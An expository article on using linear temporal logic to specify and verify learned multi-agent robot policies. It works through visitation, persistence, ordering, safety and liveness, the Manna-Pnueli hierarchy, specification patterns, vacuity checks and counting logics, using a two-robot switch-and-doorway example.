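# Temporal-logic specifications for verifying learned multi-agent policies: eventual visitation, persistence and ordering

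## Learned policies, their trajectories and the language of temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how conditions change over time. It can state that an event eventually happens, never happens, or happens before another. Computer scientists use it to specify what programs should do and to check that they do it. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed it for reasoning about concurrent programs, including operating systems, which produce no final result and normally never halt. His model required only that a system have states and move between them in discrete steps, and he included programs that control robots among such systems.

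Many of the programs that drive robots are now neural networks, whose behaviour is learned rather than written line by line. When several such networks act in the same space, the people responsible for them want to know whether each robot reaches its goal and stays there, whether the robots collide, and whether they act in the right order. Temporal logic can express each of these requirements as a formula with exact truth conditions. Evaluating such a formula first requires defining what it is true or false of.

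### A joint policy and the trajectories it produces

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase these rewards. A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and today it is usually a deep neural network. When there are several agents, their policies together form the *joint policy*.

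The usual model of the setting is a stochastic game, or Markov game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of players, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. A state describes the whole situation, for instance the positions of all the robots. At every step all players choose their actions simultaneously, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state.

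While training goes on, each agent faces a moving target, because the others keep changing their policies too. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, call the game non-stationary from the single agent's perspective for this reason. Verification starts once the training has stopped and the weights of all the networks are fixed. At that point nobody in the game has a free choice left. For two agents with policies π1 and π2 and a transition function T, the probability of moving from state x to state x′ is

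P(x′ | x) = Σ π1(a1 | x) · π2(a2 | x) · T(x, a1, a2, x′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions (a1, a2). Suppose that in some state robot 1 drives forward with probability 0.9 and robot 2 waits with probability 0.8. The pair (forward, wait) then has probability 0.72. If robot 1's wheels slip one time in ten, this pair contributes 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 to the probability that robot 1 has advanced and robot 2 has not moved.

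Together, the joint policy and the environment form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Multiplying these probabilities over successive steps gives the probability of any finite sequence of events, so the chain defines a probability distribution over trajectories, the sequences of joint states and actions that can occur. This assumes that each policy depends only on the current state. If a network carries memory from one step to the next, the state must include that memory.

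The chain is simple to define but quickly becomes too large to write down as agents are added. Two robots on a grid of 100 cells have 10,000 joint positions, and five robots have ten billion. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* (2026) cites the resulting exponential growth in memory and running time as the reason it avoids the joint state space altogether.

### Two robots, a switch and a doorway

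Formulas are built from *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false at one time step, rather than from coordinates or motor commands. A *labelling function* maps each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it, and a stochastic game with a labelling function is a *labelled stochastic game*. Applying the labelling function to each state of a trajectory in order produces a *trace*, the sequence of these sets.

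Take two robots in a building. A door opens while robot 1 stands on a switch, and robot 2 has to pass through the doorway to reach its goal. Robot 1 has a goal of its own, away from the switch. Five propositions are enough:

- s: robot 1 is on the switch
- d: robot 2 is in the doorway
- g1: robot 1 is at its goal
- g2: robot 2 is at its goal
- c: the robots are in collision

One recorded trajectory, eight steps long, has this trace:

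| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | – | – | true | true | true | – | – | – |
| d | – | – | – | true | – | – | – | – |
| g1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | true | true |
| g2 | – | – | – | – | true | true | – | true |
| c | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Label | { } | { } | {s} | {s, d} | {s, g2} | {g2} | {g1} | {g1, g2} |

Robot 1 reaches the switch at step 2 and holds it for three steps. Robot 2 goes through at step 3, is at its goal by step 4, leaves it at step 6, and is back at step 7. Robot 1 reaches its own goal at step 6.

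The first four propositions each concern one robot. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* uses only propositions of that kind. Each agent has its own set of propositions and its own labelling map, and the specification uses the union of these sets. Collision does not fit this scheme because it depends on both robots' positions, so the labelling function here takes the joint state as input. Verification also depends heavily on this function being correct, because a contact that it fails to label never appears in the trace.

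### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for conditions on a single trace. Its formulas combine atomic propositions and the constant "true" using ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and the temporal operators X (next) and U (until). F φ (eventually φ) abbreviates true U φ, and G φ (always φ) abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The other logical connectives, such as "or" and "implies", can be defined from ¬ and ∧.

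The truth conditions below apply to an infinite trace w, whose label at step i is w(i). Hammond and colleagues state them for paths through the state space instead.

| Formula | It holds at step i exactly when |
|---|---|
| p (an atomic proposition) | p is in w(i) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at step i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ both hold at step i |
| X φ | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to k − 1 |
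| F φ | φ holds at some step k ≥ i |
| G φ | φ holds at every step k ≥ i |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. "Eventually" and "always" include the present step. "Until" is strong in LTL, so φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens, even if φ holds at every step.

In the example, **F g1** requires robot 1 to be at its goal at some step. It is there at step 6, so the formula is true, and nothing that happens later can change that.

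**G ¬c** requires that no step contain a collision, and none of the eight recorded steps does. But LTL formulas are interpreted over infinite traces, and a ninth step could still contain a collision, so the record doesn't determine whether the formula is true. The formula is true of the record only under finite-trace semantics, which treat the episode as the whole trace.

**(¬d) U s** requires that robot 2 stay out of the doorway until robot 1 has stood on the switch. An until-formula is easiest to evaluate backwards, because φ U ψ holds at a step if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next step. At step 2, s is true, so the formula holds. At step 1, d is false and the formula holds one step later, so it holds at step 1, and by the same reasoning at step 0. The formula is therefore true of the trajectory, and nothing after step 2 can change that. It would still be true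 if robot 1 had left the switch at step 3 with robot 2 still in the doorway, so a requirement that the switch be held down while robot 2 passes through needs a different formula.

### Safety and liveness

The three formulas differ in what an observer can learn by watching. The distinction goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), where Lamport held that a correctness proof has to establish two essentially different types of property: safety, meaning that something will not happen, and liveness, meaning that something must happen. He meant them to generalise two older notions for ordinary programs, partial correctness (if the program stops, its output is right) and termination (it does stop). Lamport later recalled in a note on the paper that he took the names from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes in which they have a formally different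 meaning.

In 1977 the definitions were informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made them exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences, which here can be traces:

- P is a *safety property* if every infinite trace outside P has a finite prefix α such that no continuation of α lies in P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace α has some infinite continuation that lies in P.

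G ¬c is a safety property because any trace that violates it contains a first collision, after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. F g1 is a liveness property because any finite prefix can be extended with a state in which g1 is true. Lamport (2019) gives this argument in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* for the formula "eventually x = 3". Watching a system for a finite time can therefore refute G ¬c but never confirm it. The reverse holds for F g1, since a robot that has not reached its goal after a million steps could still reach it later.

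The formula (¬d) U s is neither a liveness property nor a safety property. If robot 2 is in the doorway before s has occurred, no continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, so it is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because a trace in which neither s nor d ever occurs violates it, even though every finite prefix of that trace can be extended to satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that combines safety and liveness. Here, the safety part is that robot 2 is never in the doorway before robot 1 has stood on the switch, and the liveness part is that robot 1 eventually stands on the switch.

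They proved that every property P splits in this way. Take the smallest safety property S that contains P, and let L be the set of all traces except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is P, and L is a liveness property. The split matters in practice because the two halves need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Liveness needs a well-foundedness argument, typically based on a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

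### Why the average reward does not answer the question

Training scores each agent by its expected discounted return. This is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1, averaged over all trajectories. A high score does not in general guarantee that the requirements hold.

The most obvious problem is the averaging, which can hide collisions. A joint policy that earns 8 points in every episode and never causes a collision has the same average as one that earns 10 points in nine episodes out of ten and −10 in the tenth, when the robots collide. Discounting adds to the problem. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight it would have at step 0, whereas either collision violates G ¬c.

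Order is harder to capture in a reward. *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that standard algorithms need a reward that depends only on the last state and action. If robot 2 is in the doorway while robot 1 is not on the switch, (¬d) U s is violated unless robot 1 stood on the switch earlier. If the state keeps no record of the past, the reward is the same in both cases. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that reward functions cannot define temporally extended tasks formally and concisely, and that they come without guarantees, so a policy may collect the reward in ways its designers did not want.

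The reward can be redefined so that its average measures how often a policy satisfies a formula. Adalat and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that remembers the relevant history, and give a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The expected undiscounted return then equals the probability of satisfying the formula. This approach requires someone to write the formula first and build the reward from it.

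### One trajectory, a probability, or every trajectory

The question of whether a joint policy satisfies a formula is ambiguous, because a formula is true or false of a single trace and a joint policy produces many traces.

In the narrowest interpretation, a specification is a claim about **one recorded trajectory**, as in the evaluation above. Checking it requires the trace and the formula, but not the networks or a model of the building. The result applies only to that run.

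Satisfaction can also be read as a **probability**. Hammond and colleagues define the satisfaction probability of a joint policy as the probability that a path satisfies the formula in the Markov chain that the policy induces from a given starting state. A requirement is then a threshold on this probability, for example that robot 1 reaches its goal with probability at least 0.95. Checking the requirement takes either a model from which to compute the probability or enough trajectories to estimate it.

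Under the strictest reading, a policy satisfies a formula only if **every possible trajectory** does. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines a violation this way: a policy fails if any trajectory from the permitted initial states violates the formula, however many others satisfy it. The survey also notes that a policy that is robust at each individual step can still become unsafe as small errors accumulate over a long run, so checking the network one decision at a time is not enough.

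A liveness property can hold with probability 1 and still fail on a possible trajectory. Suppose robot 1 stops in front of the switch and, at each step, waits or drives onto it with probability one half each. The probability that it is still waiting after n steps is 1/2^n, which tends to zero, so F s has satisfaction probability 1. Yet the trajectory on which it waits forever is possible, and it violates F s. In a finite Markov chain, a safety property that holds with probability 1 holds on every possible trajectory. A possible trajectory that violates the property does so within some finite prefix. The probability of that prefix is a product of finitely many positive step probabilities, so it is positive, and the satisfaction probability is below 1.

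## Writing visitation, persistence and ordering as formulas

"Robot 2 gets to its goal and stays there" could mean that it never leaves after its first arrival, or only that it eventually stays there forever. LTL has a formula for each meaning, and some traces satisfy one formula and violate the other. In the traces below, "…" means the last label repeats forever. The symbol ∨ means "or", and φ → ψ means "if φ, then ψ".

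### Reaching a goal, returning to it, staying there

| Family | Formula | Plain reading | Satisfying trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation | F g2 | Robot 2 is at its goal at least once | { } {g2} { } … | { } … |
| Recurrence | G F g2 | Robot 2 is at its goal infinitely often | {g2} and { } in turn, forever | {g2} {g2} { } … |
| Persistence | F G g2 | From some step on, robot 2 is always at its goal | { } {g2} { } {g2} … | {g2} and { } in turn, forever |
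| Once there, stay | G(g2 → G g2) | Robot 2 never leaves its goal after being there | { } {g2} … | { } {g2} { } {g2} … |
| Response | G(s → F d) | Whenever robot 1 is on the switch, robot 2 is in the doorway then or later | {s} {d} {s} {d} { } … | {s} {d} {s} { } … |

A robot that reaches its goal once and then leaves satisfies F g2, which is enough for some tasks. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use F goal for Mountain-Car, a control problem in which a car has to get up a hill. They use G up for Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole. For Pendulum-Swing-Up, they use F G up, which lets the pendulum swing through the upright position a few times before it stays there.

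G F g2 requires the robot to be at its goal infinitely often, which suits patrols and recharging. It sets no limit on the gaps between visits, which may grow from ten steps to a million. F G g2 is stricter. It requires the robot to be at its goal at every step from some point on, which implies G F g2, but it still allows any finite number of departures before that point.

Persistence and "once there, stay" give different results on the recorded trajectory. Robot 2 leaves its goal at step 6 and is back at step 7. If neither robot moves again, the trace satisfies F G g2. It violates G(g2 → G g2), because g2 is true at step 5 and false at step 6. This difference comes up often with a learned policy, since a small correction at the edge of the goal region can make g2 false for a single step. An engineer who considers that harmless would choose F G g2.

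The formula for "robot 2 arrives and never leaves" is F g2 ∧ G(g2 → G g2). It needs F g2 because G(g2 → G g2) also holds if robot 2 never arrives. The "stay" part, G(g2 → G g2), is equivalent to G(g2 → X g2), which compares only consecutive steps, so a checker can find a violation by searching for a step with g2 followed by a step without it.

In a response formula every trigger needs an answer at the same step or later, though one answer can serve several triggers. If the robots stop moving at step 7, the recorded trace violates G(s → F d). Robot 1 is still on the switch at step 4, after robot 2 has gone through, and d is never true again. Nothing went wrong in the building. The formula treats each of the three steps on the switch as a new request, while the requirement concerned the moment when robot 1 drives onto it. That moment is a change from ¬s to s, so a better formula is

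G((¬s ∧ X s) → X F d).

In the recorded trace, ¬s ∧ X s holds only at step 1, and robot 2 is in the doorway at step 3, so this version is true. Chechik and Păun, in *Events in Property Patterns*, also treat events as changes in the value of a variable, and extend a catalogue of standard LTL formulas to cover such events.

### Which event comes first

Because "until" is strong, the door rule (¬d) U s is false if both robots stand still forever. If robot 1 may leave the switch alone, provided that robot 2 then stays out, the right operator is *weak until*, W. An online reference, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, defines it by

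φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Strong until is weak until that also requires that ψ eventually holds, so φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. Manna and Pnueli, who call W "unless", use this equivalence in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990) to split an until-formula into its safety and liveness parts.

Both (¬d) U s and (¬d) W s accept a trace in which s and d first become true at the same step. Because time in a trace is discrete, a step labelled {s, d} may cover an interval in which robot 2 entered first. The strict form (¬d) U (s ∧ ¬d) rejects such a trace because it requires at least one step with robot 1 on the switch and the doorway empty before robot 2 enters.

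The formula F(s ∧ X F d) requires a step with s and a later step with d, but it does not fully express "first the switch, then the doorway" because it also allows robot 2 to drive through the doorway before robot 1 reaches the switch. G(d → s) requires robot 1 to be on the switch at every step at which robot 2 is in the doorway, so an earlier visit to the switch is not enough.

Six short traces tell the five formulas apart:

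| Trace | (¬d) U s | (¬d) W s | (¬d) U (s ∧ ¬d) | F(s ∧ X F d) | G(d → s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch held during the passage: { } {s} {s, d} { } … | true | true | true | true | true |
| Switch released before the passage: { } {s} { } {d} { } … | true | true | true | true | false |
| Switch pressed, no passage: { } {s} { } … | true | true | true | false | true |
| Both at the same step: { } {s, d} { } … | true | true | false | false | true |
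| A passage before and after: { } {d} {s} {d} { } … | false | false | false | true | false |
| Nothing happens: { } … | false | true | false | false | true |

The released switch is the dangerous case in this building, because robot 2 is in the doorway after the door has started to close. The trace violates only G(d → s).

Among traces in which robot 1 reaches the switch, (¬d) U s is strictly weaker than G(d → s). Every such trace that satisfies G(d → s) also satisfies (¬d) U s, but the released-switch example satisfies only (¬d) U s. The restriction is necessary because a trace in which neither d nor s ever holds satisfies G(d → s) but not (¬d) U s. G(d → s) implies (¬d) W s on every trace, so weak until needs no restriction.

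The until-formulas also constrain nothing after s first occurs, so a single press permits every later passage. If the door stays open after a press but closes behind robot 2, the specification also needs G((d ∧ X ¬d) → X((¬d) W s)). Each time robot 2 leaves the doorway, this formula makes it wait for another press before re-entering, unless robot 1 is still on the switch.

Some planning papers use "ordering constraint" in an unrelated sense. In *Prioritize Team Actions* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), it means a required ranking of the agents' totals, for example that the robot with the most sensitive data leaks no more in total along its path than any other robot.

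### The Manna and Pnueli hierarchy

F g2, G F g2 and F G g2 are all liveness properties, but an observer can confirm only F g2 from a finite trace. Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy captures this difference. It starts from a set of finite traces that count as good, such as those that end with robot 2 at its goal, and classifies a property by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must be good.

| Class | Good prefixes | Formulas in the class |
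|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G ¬c, G(g2 → G g2), (¬d) W s, G(d → s) |
| Guarantee | at least one | F g2, (¬d) U s, (¬d) U (s ∧ ¬d), F(s ∧ X F d) |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | G F g2, G(s → F d) |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | F G g2 |

The response formula G(s → F d) is a recurrence property because a trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes end with no press still waiting for a passage. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, calls the whole class of recurrence properties "response".

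A formula's class determines what a checker can conclude from a finite trace. A finite trace is enough to detect any violation of a safety property and any satisfaction of a guarantee property. It is also enough to detect some violations of (¬d) U s, which is a guarantee property. No finite trace can show whether G F g2, F G g2 or G(s → F d) holds, because every finite trace can be extended to satisfy the formula or to violate it.

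Safety and guarantee properties also belong to both the recurrence and the persistence class, so the table lists each formula under its narrowest class. *Obligation* properties combine safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not". For example, Adalat and colleagues use F(intruder_breach) ∧ G(¬collision) in a pursuit-evasion game. A collision violates this formula immediately, but no finite trace can show that it holds. *Reactivity* properties combine recurrence and persistence properties in the same way. For instance, G F s → G F d requires robot 2 to pass through the doorway infinitely often if robot 1 returns to the switch infinitely often.

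Negating a safety property gives a guarantee property, and negating a recurrence property gives a persistence property, and vice versa. A tool that searches for a violation of G F g2 therefore looks for a trace that satisfies F G ¬g2, on which robot 2 is never at its goal after some point.

A formula's class also limits the kind of automaton that can check it. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, from the documentation of the temporal-logic software library Spot, shows which kinds of automaton correspond to which classes and gives a command that reports the class of any formula.

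- For a safety property, a finite automaton is enough. It rejects as soon as no continuation of the prefix can satisfy the formula.
- For a guarantee property, the automaton can stop at its first accepting state, since every continuation is then acceptable.
- A recurrence property needs a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. This automaton can be deterministic, meaning that each label leads to exactly one next state.
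- For a persistence property such as F G g2, no deterministic Büchi automaton exists. Whether an arrival is the final one depends on the future, and a deterministic automaton has only the past to go on.

Spot can also build a monitor from a formula outside the safety class, but the monitor detects only prefixes that cannot be extended to satisfy the formula. F g2 has no such prefixes, so its monitor never raises an alarm, even if g2 never holds.

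Properties in both the safety and guarantee classes are the easiest to check, since whether they hold depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. For example, g1 ∧ X g1 concerns only the first two steps. Yang and colleagues proved that these properties are also the only LTL objectives for which a learning algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a near-optimal policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment.

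### Specification patterns

The hierarchy classifies formulas that someone has already written. The slides *Specification Checking* object to using it with engineers for this reason, since engineers would do better to start with what a requirement means than with how a formula is structured. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's 1999 paper *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* presents a catalogue organised by meaning, with ready-made formulas in several specification languages. Its opening example shows why people need one. The requirement is that an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there, and the LTL formula for this contains five nested untils.

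The catalogue has eight patterns. Four concern whether something occurs: absence, universality, existence and bounded existence (a set number of times). The other four concern order: precedence, response, and a "chain" version of each for sequences of events. Every pattern also has a scope, the stretch of the execution over which it must hold. The scope can be the whole execution, the part before R, the part after Q, the part between Q and R, or the part after Q until R, where R need not occur.

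Most of the formulas above are instances of specification patterns. Visitation uses the existence pattern, G ¬c uses absence, and "once there, stay" uses universality, applied to g2 with the scope "after g2". Persistence has no pattern of its own, but substituting G g2 into the existence pattern expresses it.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 real specifications from at least 35 sources to test whether they fit the patterns. They matched 511, or 92 per cent, to a pattern. Response accounted for 245, universality for 119 and absence for 85. The 92 per cent is slightly inflated, because they and people connected with them had written 139 of the specifications after the catalogue existed, and all of those fit. Without them the share is 372 of 416, or 89 per cent. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, either because the formula did not match its prose description or because it made no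 sense. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would prevent such errors, but had only anecdotal evidence.

Spot sorts 55 formulas from an earlier version of the catalogue into the Manna and Pnueli classes: 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and six are others. A finite trace can expose a violation of a safety property, but not of a response property over the whole execution, which is a recurrence property. Such response properties made up 241 of the 555 specifications in the survey, so recurrence properties are a larger share of the specifications than of the formulas.

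Someone who copies a formula from the catalogue still has to check what it means. The 1999 version of precedence requires the enabling event to come strictly first, but the mapping in Specification Patterns, (¬P) W S, also accepts both events at the same step. Scopes can cause a more serious mistake, because a scoped formula is true if the event that delimits the scope never occurs. An engineer who thinks of the door rule as "no passage before the switch" might choose absence of d before s, whose formula is F s → ((¬d) U s). If robot 1 never reaches the switch, F s is false and the whole formula is true, even if robot 2 repeatedly forces its way through the doorway. The precedence formula (¬d) W s is false on that trace.

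### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

Two robots that start apart, away from the doorway, and never move satisfy G ¬c, (¬d) W s, G(d → s) and G(g2 → G g2). Manna and Pnueli describe the same problem with mutual exclusion, the rule that no two processes may be in their critical sections at the same time, which a program satisfies if it never lets any process into its critical section. Manna and Pnueli suggest using the classes as a checklist, considering for each class whether the system has a requirement of that type and whether the specification already includes it. For the two robots, this would show that F G g1 and F G g2 are missing.

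A single formula can also be true without the behaviour it was meant to test. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verify 18 temporal properties of drone teams that search a grid for targets. Their property C3 concerns whether the team becomes aware of a target that one drone has found. The paper prints it as

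F(found → F team_aware),

with a required probability of at least 0.85. An implication is true whenever its condition is false. If no drone has found a target at step 0, then found → F team_aware is true at step 0, and the whole formula is true whatever happens afterwards. Its negation is G found ∧ G ¬team_aware, so the only violating traces are those in which found is true at every step from the start and the team never becomes aware.

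The formula that matches C3's purpose is G(found → F team_aware), with G in place of the outer F. Two neighbouring properties in the table correctly use an outer G, one about sent messages arriving and one about received messages changing a drone's actions. Farooq and Iqbal count C3 among the 16 properties that hold, but the formula as printed is no evidence that the drones share what they find. The error may affect only the printed table, since they leave the complete encodings to supplementary material.

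A *vacuity check* finds such cases mechanically. It replaces one part of a formula with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy and evaluates the formula again. If the formula is still true, that part did not affect the result. With "false" in place of team_aware, the printed C3 becomes F ¬found, which is true of every trace that starts without a find. The same replacement turns the corrected formula into G ¬found, which is true only if no drone ever finds a target. For a response formula, the check amounts to counting the satisfying trajectories that contain the trigger. If G(s → F d) holds in 1,000 episodes and robot 1 stood on the switch in three of them, only those three episodes test the response.

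Property L6 in the same study, F terminal with probability 1, passes a vacuity check because replacing "terminal" with "false" makes it false. But the environment ends every episode after 200 steps or when the drones have captured every target. If "terminal" marks the end of an episode, as it appears to, every episode satisfies L6, even one in which no drone moves.

Tests with deliberately bad traces catch both problems. Before verification, the engineer writes a few short traces that break the requirement in different ways and a few that meet it, then checks that the formula is false on the first group and true on the second. The six door traces are such a test set. For C3, the single trace { } {found} { } … is enough, because the team never becomes aware and the printed formula is still true. For L6, the problem appears while the engineer is writing the traces, because the simulator cannot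 produce one that violates L6. Running a deliberately bad policy, such as one that keeps every drone still, would also reveal the problem, because L6 would hold with probability 1 for that policy too.

Comparing a specification's formulas can reveal further slips. The drones have three targets. L3 requires them to capture at least three with probability at least 0.70, and L4 requires them to capture all targets within 200 steps with probability at least 0.50. Since no episode lasts longer than 200 steps, the two formulas appear to describe the same event. Farooq and Iqbal report a probability of 43.8 per cent for L4, yet list it as the only liveness property that fails. If that figure is right, L3 must fail as well, unless "captured" means something different in the two formulas.

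## Requirements that concern several agents at once

In the recorded trajectory, robot 2 reaches its goal at step 4 and robot 1 reaches its goal at step 6. F g1 ∧ F g2 is then satisfied, whatever happens later. F(g1 ∧ g2), which requires both robots to be at their goals at the same step, is not yet satisfied at step 6 because robot 2 has just left. It becomes true at step 7, when robot 2 comes back. "Both robots reach their goals" could mean either formula, and requirements about guarding, patrolling and meeting are ambiguous in similar ways.

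### Together, in turn or separately

The formula F(g1 ∧ g2) implies F g1 ∧ F g2, since any step at which both robots are at their goals satisfies both g1 and g2. The converse does not hold. In the trace {g2} {g1} { } …, each robot reaches its goal, but they are never at their goals at the same step.

The joint and separate versions agree for recurrence with "or". Suppose the robots guard the building's entrance, and let p1 and p2 mean that robot 1 and robot 2, respectively, are there. Then G F(p1 ∨ p2) is equivalent to G F p1 ∨ G F p2. If one robot returns infinitely often, the entrance is occupied infinitely often, so the second formula implies the first. Conversely, if each robot visits only finitely often, the entrance stays empty after the last visit, so G F(p1 ∨ p2) is false. The argument works for any finite team but fails if new robots keep joining, since an endless series of robots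 could visit once each.

F G(p1 ∨ p2) is weaker than F G p1 ∨ F G p2. If the two robots take turns at the entrance, so that {p1} and {p2} alternate forever, the first formula holds because the entrance is never empty, but the second fails because neither robot stays there permanently.

| Operator | Joint version with "and" | Joint version with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| F | F(p1 ∧ p2) is stronger than F p1 ∧ F p2 | F(p1 ∨ p2) equals F p1 ∨ F p2 |
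| G | G(p1 ∧ p2) equals G p1 ∧ G p2 | G(p1 ∨ p2) is weaker than G p1 ∨ G p2 |
| G F | G F(p1 ∧ p2) is stronger than G F p1 ∧ G F p2 | G F(p1 ∨ p2) equals G F p1 ∨ G F p2 |
| F G | F G(p1 ∧ p2) equals F G p1 ∧ F G p2 | F G(p1 ∨ p2) is weaker than F G p1 ∨ F G p2 |

The alternating trace separates all four unequal pairs.

The equalities hold for each trace but do not extend to claims about a whole joint policy. Suppose the robots toss a coin at the start to decide which one will patrol the entrance forever. Every trajectory satisfies G F(p1 ∨ p2), but G F p1 and G F p2 each hold with probability 1/2. Probabilities for single robots also do not determine the probability that the robots meet. If F g1 and F g2 each hold with probability 0.95, then F g1 ∧ F g2 holds with probability at least 0.90, but the probability of F(g1 ∧ g2) could be zero.

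The version a designer wants depends on the task. In the last row below, r1 means that robot 1 is in the meeting room, and r2 means that robot 2 is.

| Requirement | Formula | Problem with a tempting alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone arrives, at any time | F g1 ∧ F g2 | F(g1 ∧ g2) rejects robots that arrive and leave at different times |
| Everyone arrives and stays | F G g1 ∧ F G g2 | F(g1 ∧ g2) accepts robots that leave again |
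| Someone is always on watch | G(p1 ∨ p2) | G p1 ∨ G p2 forbids taking turns |
| All meet | F(r1 ∧ r2) | F r1 ∧ F r2 accepts robots that miss each other |

The formula G(p1 ∨ p2) requires at least one robot to be at the entrance at every step. Robots that start elsewhere violate it at step 0, so for them the designer would use F G(p1 ∨ p2). Both formulas allow a trace to have {p1} at one step and {p2} at the next, although the entrance may have been empty between the two steps. Adding G((p1 ∧ X ¬p1) → p2), and the same formula with p1 and p2 swapped, requires each robot to stay until the other has arrived.

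A requirement that two robots meet is easy to get wrong when any of several rooms will do. Suppose a1 and b1 mean that robot 1 is in room A or room B, and a2 and b2 mean the same for robot 2. The formula F((a1 ∨ b1) ∧ (a2 ∨ b2)) is satisfied even if robot 1 waits in room A while robot 2 waits in room B. The correct formula is F((a1 ∧ a2) ∨ (b1 ∧ b2)), which requires both robots to be in the same room at the same time.

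An engineer can check F g1 ∧ F g2 on each robot's log separately. Checking F(r1 ∧ r2), which requires r1 and r2 to hold at the same moment, takes both logs on a common clock. So does checking any rule about order, such as (¬g2) U g1, which keeps robot 2 from its goal until robot 1 has reached its own. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* notes that methods which split a team's specification into one task per agent do not yet handle such coupled requirements. The formulas stay short, though, and nine until-formulas joined by "and" are enough to make ten robots arrive in a fixed order.

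### Counting robots instead of naming them

LTL formulas become long when a requirement specifies how many robots must do something but not which ones. To say that at least five of ten robots are at the charging station, the direct formula lists all 252 groups of five. For at least ten of twenty robots, it lists 184,756 groups. Adding a robot to the team means rewriting the formula.

*Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018) replaces such lists with a counting proposition. In the logic cLTL, [a, m] is true at a step if at least m robots satisfy the atomic proposition a at that step. The formula G F [a, m] requires at least m robots to satisfy a at the same time, infinitely often. A richer logic, cLTL+, allows a temporal formula inside the brackets, so [G F a, m] requires at least m robots to each satisfy a infinitely often, but not necessarily at the same time.

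For a finite team, G F [a, m] implies [G F a, m], because there are only finitely many groups of m robots, so at least one group must satisfy a together infinitely often. With m = 1 the two formulas are equivalent, as in the earlier equality for G F(p1 ∨ p2). With m = 2 and two robots, they become G F(p1 ∧ p2) and G F p1 ∧ G F p2, which are not equivalent.

An engineer can express some cLTL requirements without a new logic. The labelling function takes the joint state as input, so it can count the robots at the station and produce an atomic proposition "at least five are charging". Such counting does not work for [G F a, m], since no single state shows which robots will keep coming back.

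Ye and colleagues impose the ordering constraint d_1 ≤ d_2 ≤ … ≤ d_n, where d_i is the number of steps robot i spends outside a designated set of secret states. For paths of limited length, an LTL formula could list every permitted combination of visits. Without a limit, no LTL formula can express the constraint, because a finite automaton cannot track an unbounded difference between two counts. Ye and colleagues therefore keep the constraint outside the formula. Their algorithm finds the best plan that satisfies the team's LTL task, checks the ordering, and moves on to the next-best plans if the check fails.

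### Neighbours and networks

Many team requirements concern only the robots near a given robot or connected to it. *Graph temporal logic* (GTL) represents agents as nodes of a graph whose nodes and edges both have labels. Its basic operator requires at least N of a node's neighbours, reached over edges that meet some condition, to satisfy a formula. Cubuktepe, Xu and Topcu (2020), in *Distributed Policy Synthesis of Multi-Agent Systems with Graph Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a police patrol in which the officer at one node, or a neighbouring officer, has to visit a certain intersection every three hours. GTL operators can also have time limits. One formula in the paper requires that, at every step from 0 to 10, at least two neighbours over edges labelled 4 or less have a value of at least 3 within the next three steps, so evaluating it takes 13 steps of a trajectory.

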